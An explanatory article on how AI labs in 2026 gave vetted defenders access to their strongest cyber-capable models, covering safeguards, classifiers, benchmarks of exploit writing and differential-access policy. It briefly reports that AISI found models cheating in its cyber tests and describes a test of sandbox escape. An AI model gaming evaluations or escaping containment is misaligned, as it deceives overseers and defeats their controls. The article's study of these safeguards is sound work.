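# Giving vetted partners a lab's most capable AI model instead of a specialised variant

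## What vetted access to a flagship model is

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had yet made, and declined to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave access to eleven named organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 more that build or maintain software on which other systems depend. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners would find and fix security flaws in that software before attackers got models of similar strength.

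Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "general-purpose", meaning it is for writing, analysis, programming and much else. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison also treated it as a general-purpose model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he described it as similar to Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, and thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

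A week later, OpenAI offered defenders a specialised variant instead. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to be more useful for security work and less likely to refuse it. Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that roughly 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, while OpenAI meant to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only its highest tier would get the new model.

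In vetted access, a lab checks who a customer is and what they want to do, then gives them access that the public does not have. The lab can provide either its flagship model or a specialised variant this way. A flagship is the most capable general-purpose model the lab offers to anyone outside the company at a given time, whether or not the public can buy it. A specialised variant is a version of a model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, for one field. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a flagship, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber was a specialised variant. Both labs have revised their offers several times since, and OpenAI now has one of each.

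### What a lab can vary

A partner's version of the model can differ from the public version in its weights, its trained refusals, the filters around it, and whether the user may write prompts.

A model is made up of learned numbers called weights, so two products with the same weights are the same model even if their names differ. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together on 9 June 2026, share the same weights. Any customer could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the partners. Anthropic described them as one underlying model and charged the same price for both. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported it in the same terms. Partners reached Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programming interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They do not receive the weights, so a lab can keep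 filtering their requests and withdraw access later.

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request because it was trained to. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model of February 2026, to refuse plainly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). This behaviour is part of the model's weights, so a lab cannot remove it as it would a filter. The usual way to reduce refusals is more training, which produces a different model. The distinction between refusals and filters has since become a little less clear. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, so that its threshold for refusing can shift, and makes it more cautious for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same weights can refuse one person more than another.

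Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that read requests and answers. When they detect a risk, they either block the exchange or hand the request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex fell back to GPT-5.2. Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 on most requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and on suspected attempts at distillation, which means training another model on its answers to copy its abilities. The user gets a notice each time. Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

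A lab can lift classifiers for one field and keep them for another. Under Anthropic's June plans, security partners would get the model without the cyber classifiers, while selected biologists would get it without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber ones still on.

When OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its security programme, in August 2026, it compared the effects of trained refusals and classifiers (the filters outside the model). The test, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), used requests for advanced attack techniques, such as ways round a login or chains of exploits (working methods of using a flaw to break into or disrupt a system). GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on. With the outer filters removed for approved users, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself still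 refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised variant with fewer trained refusals, completed 95.0%. These requests were near the offensive end of security work, so the results don't apply to investigating a break-in or checking a patch, where OpenAI expected removing the filters to help a good deal.

The last way access arrangements differ is in whether the user can prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer a model towards harm, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished patch or a security alert. Anthropic's Claude Security product has worked this way since 21 August 2026. A customer picks a body of code, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of findings, each with a category, severity and confidence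 ratings, and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Any interactive repair afterwards uses the models the customer already had.

The same test applies to products that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets a security company apply to offer a defensive tool if its customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Companies cannot yet apply to offer tools whose customers can write prompts. OpenAI does not allow companies to use ordinary Daybreak access in customer-facing products, and sends those that want to build such products to a separate partner programme.

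### Four kinds of offer

In practice the labs have combined these settings into four offers.

The fullest form of vetted access is **the flagship with lighter safeguards**, in which the partner gets the strongest general-purpose model with some of the blocks lifted for its line of work. Mythos 5 and its successors are the clearest examples. Mythos Preview also belongs in this group, although the public had no version of it. Anthropic still tells approved users to expect some refusals and classifier blocks even for permitted work, and it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level of access. OpenAI now offers this form of access too, with "reduced refusals" on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for organisations in Daybreak Red, the upper of its two access tiers.

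**The flagship with full safeguards** is the ordinary commercial product, such as Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra on a paid plan. It can do a fair amount of defensive work. At launch, Astra would review code for security problems and write patches, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but it refused to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Vetting can add very little to the ordinary product. Organisations in Daybreak got Astra only days before paying customers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while OpenAI kept the model's strongest security abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

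Fine-tuning **a specialised variant** can teach the model new skills and make it refuse less. OpenAI did both with GPT-5.4-Cyber. It lowered the model's threshold for refusing and added the ability to take apart compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software ships, without their source code. A buyer who wants only fewer refusals may therefore get a model with different strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI also did not expect such variants to stay ahead for long, and predicted in April that future models would "rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today".

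**An earlier model**, or at least a less capable one, can reach users in two ways. It can answer requests that a flagship's classifiers flag, as Opus 4.8 does for Fable 5. It can also be offered to vetted users with lighter safeguards, instead of the flagship. Until 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered several Opus models and Sonnet 5 but not Mythos, so a security team could pass the checks and still get a less capable model than the partners in Project Glasswing had.

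Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, has changed what it offers but kept its name. In August it removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. It still reduces refusals on that model and on some of the GPT-6 series, but the current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. An organisation that has had only Blue approval since the summer therefore now has lighter safeguards on a predecessor of the flagship, not on the flagship itself. A programme's name is a poor guide to its members' access unless the model, the safeguards and the date are also given.

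### Why a coding model finds security flaws

Both labs link hacking skill to more general abilities. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to its strength in reasoning and agentic coding. In agentic coding, a model takes many programming steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. OpenAI wrote in April that steady gains in agentic coding had direct consequences for security.

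Most security flaws are programming mistakes. The programmer did not foresee some input, and the program does something it should not when that input arrives. To fix an ordinary bug, a programmer reads the code, works out what it will do with a given input, compares that with what it should do, and runs a test. Finding a security flaw takes the same steps, but with stranger inputs. Exploiting the flaw then requires writing and debugging more code.

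Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually good security, for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public code. It is a small check that skips part of a network message when a number in it is too low. A competent programmer could write that check, but it was hard to notice that it was missing from a large body of old code.

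Much ordinary automated testing feeds a program huge numbers of inputs and waits for something to break, so it catches a mistake only if one of those inputs happens to trigger it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, testing tools had run one faulty line five million times without catching the problem that Mythos Preview found there. A model that can follow the logic of the code can work backwards to the input that would trigger the mistake.

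The ability to work for long periods also matters. OpenAI noted in February that its models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or days. Serious attacks often require such sustained work, because a single flaw may achieve little. Mythos Preview linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

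The labs are describing their own products here, but open-source maintainers had noticed the change too. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, as saying that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or low-quality until about a month earlier, when they became good and real across all open-source projects. Few people had access to Mythos Preview at the time, so it is unlikely to explain such a broad shift.

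If the two skills are this close, a lab can't readily sell one without the other. The skill is dual-use, meaning it serves both protection and attack. OpenAI's example is a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from the code's owner or from somebody planning to break into a system that runs it. A lab that wants to help only the owner needs to know something about who is asking, because the request is worded the same in both cases.

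### Releases from February to November 2026

Labs were withholding models or releasing them in stages before any of these programmes existed. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019, starting with the smallest version, because it was concerned about misuse. It began testing its models' cybersecurity abilities in 2023 and added specific safeguards in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on practice hacking contests rose from 27% to 76% between August and November of that year.

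Over 2026, the advantage of vetting for Anthropic's partners changed from early access to lifted safeguards. Partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could use a model of its class. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 then launched on the same day, and so did their successors (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also lists an interruption in access to Mythos 5, after which the company restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

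OpenAI has released its specialised variants after its general-purpose models. GPT-5.5-Cyber entered a limited preview two weeks after GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, reported on 24 September that the next variant was on its way, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* followed on 5 November, nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, a defender who relies on specialised variants has to use the previous variant or the new general-purpose model, under whatever safeguards apply to it.

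| Date in 2026 | Lab | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified security users |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Limited preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5: all customers. Mythos 5: Glasswing partners |
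| Before 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | General users, with lighter safeguards in Daybreak Blue |
| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers, with no direct prompting of Mythos |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak organisations, then paying customers |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program in three tiers | Verified professionals, on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
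| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2: all customers. Mythos 5.2: vetted security and life-science organisations |

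## How far the flagship models are ahead of earlier ones

Claude Mythos Preview came two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and its lead varied by task. It was far better at turning a known security flaw into a working attack. Its lead in ordinary programming was smaller, and researchers still disagree about how much better it was at finding flaws. By November 2026, a newer model on general sale had outscored the restricted flagship from late summer on nearly every test in Anthropic's own comparison.

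Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Anthropic tested its own models on many of them. Outside testers have since used their own tasks and also found a large improvement in April, though a smaller one than readers would expect from Anthropic's most quoted figure.

### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in April 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change that passes tests it has not seen. Mythos Preview solved 93.9% and Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%, so the share of failures fell by about two thirds. Anthropic published the scores in Mythos Preview's system card, its report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the card's capabilities chapter, the scores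 are averages over five trials.

The problems and their solutions are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Anthropic removed tasks where the model's answer looked memorised, and the gain remained no matter how strict the filter was. Anthropic left a different benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the card because it could not resolve the same concern there.

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 old flaws in real open-source software. The model reads a general description of a flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Anthropic allowed one attempt at each task and reported 83% for Mythos Preview, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, uses a corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6 from a later Anthropic system card, which cuts Mythos Preview's lead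 from 16 points to nine. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that the best models are already close to the highest achievable score. If so, the nine-point gap could understate the difference in skill.

The most quoted comparison involves the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox 147, and the browser's developer, Mozilla, fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. Anthropic then built a test around the old version. The model gets 50 groups of crashes and must develop one of them into an exploit that copies a secret to another folder, which a web page's code should never be able to do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview and partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 had produced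 two exploits in several hundred attempts. The system card describes five trials for each group of crashes, or 250 in all. If the 181 exploits came from those 250 trials, the success rate was 72%.

None of the 181 successful runs would have taken over a real user's computer unaided, because the test ran only Firefox's engine for web-page code, without the sandbox that keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the machine. Nearly all the successful runs also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. The ratio of 181 to 2 therefore mostly reflects how reliably the models exploited flaws, rather than how many they could exploit.

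### Harder tests of exploit writing

When Mythos Preview came out, most existing security tests were too easy for it. Anthropic tested it ten times on each of 35 puzzles from Cybench, a collection of practice hacking puzzles, and it solved them every time, so the test can't show how far ahead of earlier models it is.

Two harder academic benchmarks appeared over the next few weeks. They require an exploit that does something useful to an attacker, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly stopped once the model proved that a flaw could be triggered. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on both.

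ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns to build an exploit, and three trials under each of two sets of prompts. A program checks how many of 16 steps it completed, from triggering the flaw up to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the standard tools, although one did so on two flaws with its developer's own tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts.

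One of those creators, Seunghyun Lee, looked closely at a few of the attempts. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed a more reliable method with the author of one of them, but they had dismissed it as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried out that method even though no public description of it existed. This suggests, more strongly than a score does, that the model was doing more than repeating published attacks.

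ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. Each model had two hours per flaw, with some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through a different flaw in the same program also count. Mythos Preview has a large lead on both counts, but it failed on most of the flaws. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited under these conditions, so by the stricter count Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of those.

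The margin was narrower in a third test, on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that thieves had stolen from after the models' training data ended, and allowed eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the runner-up.

Epoch AI combined around fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, launched about two weeks after Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, its closest rival, is uncertain, though Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better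 at exploits.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models from several labs on the same security tasks since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of AISI test. In the shorter kind, the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. It had five attempts at each task and could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

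The longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 machines and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part.

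AISI first tested an early version of the model and later received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Epoch AI pointed out that people who saw no difference between the two labs' models had often compared GPT-5.5 with the early version. Anthropic's partners got the newer one. With only ten attempts per model, chance could explain the difference on The Last Ones. Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, and the exploit benchmarks are stronger evidence of a lead over GPT-5.5.

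AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend, but it is unclear how far, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under the test's low limit of 2.5 million tokens, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

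AISI found that recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so tests with a small budget tend to understate a new flagship's lead.

The results are also weak evidence of how well the models could attack a well-defended company, because the ranges had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In another outside test, described in the system card, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches. In July, AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, so some successes may not reflect the skill a test was built to measure.

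### Whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws

The evidence for a big advance is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Defenders mostly care about finding flaws, and attackers have to find one before they can exploit it. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 organisations and found 142% more in April, and 262% more in May, than in 2025. Some of those organisations were using Mythos Preview, but they were also spending far more on the search, with Anthropic alone offering up to $100 million in credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

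Carlini and colleagues report that the run in which Mythos Preview found its OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. A fair comparison would give Opus 4.6 a thousand runs too.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test compares models over equal numbers of runs. It covers about a thousand open-source projects, and each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where outside data enters the programs. The worst crash the model causes is graded from 1 to 5 by severity. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and one in grade 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two mildest grades and a handful in grades 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. It therefore caused a little over twice as many crashes as either earlier model, and its lead was much larger among the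 severe ones. The test doesn't separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, and a run may cost more with one model than with another.

Some evidence suggests that much cheaper models can do part of the job. The startup AISLE, whose work Epoch AI cites, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code known to contain one is easier than finding it in a whole project. But Anthropic also narrowed the search, by having the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for the chance of an interesting flaw and then assigning separate copies to different files, starting with the highest-rated. Someone with a small model could search the same way and afford many more attempts.

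Dealing with false alarms would be harder. A model that flags the vulnerable file but also flags hundreds of good ones leaves people with a lot of checking, and a test that uses only vulnerable code can't measure this. Mythos Preview seems to have an advantage here because it can often prove a flaw by writing an exploit for it. Human reviewers hired by Anthropic checked 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The internet company Cloudflare, one of the partners, also noted that few of its findings were false.

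Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest a smaller lead. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and if few flaws were left in it, even a much better model would have found little.

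AISLE's test and the curl result make it hard to claim that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws it found. Neither required the models to write a working attack, so they don't count against its lead in exploits. Epoch AI reached much the same view, seeing a clear advance in exploits, an uncertain one in finding flaws, and a practical gain from better sorting of the results.

### The gap in November 2026

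The first gains after Mythos Preview were smaller. Anthropic described Mythos 5 (June 2026) as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on security tasks, though far ahead of Opus 4.8, then the strongest Opus model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same weights, followed on 9 November. The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. FrontierCode 2.0, by the coding company Cognition, grades a model's changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, requires a model to carry out complete attacks on simulated systems, much like AISI's ranges. CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can find flaws already listed in the public catalogue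 of known vulnerabilities.

| Test | Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (Fable) | 32.4% (Fable) | 45.5% |
| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% (Mythos) | 61.7% (Mythos) | 67.6% without safeguards |
| CVE Rediscovery | 89.6% (Mythos) | 78.3% (Mythos) | 81.3% without safeguards |

The new flagships scored between 11 and 17 points higher than their immediate predecessors. They led Opus 5.5 by less than nine points on the two security tests and by less than four on coding. Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work.

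Opus 5.5 had also overtaken Mythos 5.1 on both security tests. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic found it substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its security tests. The system card reporting this refers to a risk report of August 2026, and by 6 October Opus 5.5 was on the list of models open to verified security teams. The restricted flagship had therefore lost its lead to a model on general sale within about two months at most, and probably within weeks.

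Ordinary customers could not use all of that strength, because Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and 81.3% only with its safeguards off. Approved security teams could get much closer to it. In other work, any customer could benefit from Opus 5.5's lead. With its normal safeguards on, it beat Fable 5.1 on coding, robotics, computer use and scientific research, and trailed it only on one of two scores for an office-work test. A partner who stayed with Mythos models through October would have been using the weaker model for most purposes.

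Fable 5.2 made its largest gains outside security. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made from paid freelance projects, it scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 39.4% for Opus 5.5. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, and Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher on one measure of office work.

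These figures need some care because Anthropic chose the tests and published the results. The models also did not all run at the same effort setting, which controls how much computing a model uses for an answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon's coding score came from medium effort. On CyScenarioBench, each lab had its own set of tasks, so the scores are more useful for comparing Anthropic's models with one another than with OpenAI's.

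The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each system card at length, judged the new model "moderately more capable than the old model". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology exercise in which participants prepared research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to prepare without it, up from an estimate of 8.4 days for reports prepared with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

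### Open models and unreleased models

A flagship model's lead over open-weight models matters more for security than its lead over the lab's own previous model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lead over open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

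AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs on a range called The Last Ones. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on the range. A full run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. AISI warned that open models might not match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at the same speed.

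In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

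Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that distance. Moonshot released it in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compared it with Anthropic's June flagship on three new ranges running basic defences such as antivirus software. On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither finished the hardest range. There were too few attempts to establish that the models are equal, and the ranges tested attacks on networks rather than the exploit-writing in which Mythos Preview had stood out. Still, the result suggests that open-weight models stayed around five months behind the best closed models despite the jump in April.

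By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and the labs also have models that nobody outside can use. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A flagship is therefore the strongest model a lab offers, rather than the strongest it has. This was also true in April, as Anthropic's security researchers had been working with Mythos Preview for about a month before the company announced it.

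## Why labs restrict the model and still give defenders the strongest one

In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave the same reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public and for giving it to defenders: the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

1. A model that can find and fix security flaws can also help someone exploit them.
2. Other developers will soon have models as strong, and attackers will get hold of some of them.
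3. Repairing the world's software will take longer than that.
4. Defenders of the most widely used software should therefore have the strongest model first.

Few people dispute that the skill is dual-use, so the argument depends mostly on timing. Anthropic thought that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years" and expected models to improve substantially within months. On those estimates, no realistic head start would give defenders enough time to finish that work, but one could let them fix the worst flaws in the most important programs. That is why Anthropic began with the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services.

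Anthropic could also have kept the model entirely to itself. That would have removed the risk of a partner misusing or leaking it, but the flaws would still have been there when the next lab reached the same level.

### Why a weaker model would not do

A more cautious plan would be to give defenders an older model and lock the new one away. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the older model finds 60 of them, which the owner fixes. Attackers then get a newer model that can find 80. At least 20 of those are still open, the owner does not know about them, and an attacker may need only one. If the owner had used the newer model first, an attacker with the same model would find much less. (The numbers are invented, and two runs of the same model never find exactly the same flaws.)

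How well this describes Mythos Preview depends on how many flaws older models miss, which the AISLE and curl results leave in doubt. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Fortune (2026) that smaller models may achieve comparable results, but only with more technical skill, careful prompting and better-designed tools. A large software company can supply all three, but volunteers who maintain an open-source project often can't, so they would lose more from being given a weaker model.

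The case for giving defenders the strongest model is stronger when they are deciding which flaws to fix first. According to Epoch AI, two of the partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that Mythos Preview could link several minor bugs into a serious attack. A team with a weaker model would see only minor bugs and leave them until later, with no warning that an attacker with a stronger model could combine them.

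### Differential access

Policy researchers had worked out much of this reasoning by June 2025, ten months before Mythos Preview, under the name "differential access". The idea is to shape who can use a model with strong hacking skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The researchers described three approaches, from the loosest to the strictest:

- **Promote access** suits models with modest skills. The developer makes the model widely available, possibly with its weights, and actively encourages defenders to use it through early access, funding or technical help.
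- **Manage access** suits the middle of the range. The developer checks who users are and gives the more trusted ones more of the model's abilities, while everyone else gets a version that blocks dual-use requests.
- **Deny by default** is for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get access, under close monitoring, or the developer runs the model for them and passes on the results.

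The developer chooses mainly by the model's capability, rated from 0 (no security skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 for one skill and 5 for another is rated 5.

Defenders get some access even under the strictest approach. The researchers argued that if a developer shuts out all defenders, an "offensive overhang" builds up, in which software stays as weak as before while hostile states develop, steal or download models that can break it.

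The researchers used two measures, criticality and maturity, to decide which defenders should get access first. Criticality is how much damage an attack on the organisation would cause. Maturity covers both the organisation's own security and its ability to use a new AI tool. "Keystone defenders", such as the makers of major operating systems, score high on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many operators of power and water systems, are just as critical but often lack the staff to use the model. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, are less critical but can improve other people's software. The researchers would give access first to keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors, although the latter would need far more help.

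One of their worked examples, a "rapid response force", looks a lot like Project Glasswing. Companies usually release software, discover its flaws, and then rely on millions or billions of users to install the fixes. That cycle becomes too slow as AI speeds up attacks. In the example, a developer therefore gathers a small group of keystone defenders, who use its model to check their products before release and look for intruders in their networks. Members have to verify their identity and may have to accept monitoring. They also need ways to work together without showing each other trade secrets, and governments might have to protect them from antitrust claims.

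The researchers listed Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco as examples of keystone defenders. All six were among Glasswing's launch partners, with the Linux Foundation representing Linux. The researchers classed the scheme as managed access. Anthropic was stricter in April, because it gave the public no version of Mythos Preview.

The researchers also considered giving defenders a narrower model. A highly capable general-purpose model may have dangerous knowledge, of biology for instance, that a security team doesn't need. A developer could train a smaller model to copy only the security skills, or try to remove the rest from the original model. But the researchers warned that limiting a model's general abilities also makes it less useful for defence. This is a particular problem if hacking skill comes largely from general strength in coding and reasoning,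 as Anthropic says it does in Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic's own policy required

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision to keep Mythos Preview off the market "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's published set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models.

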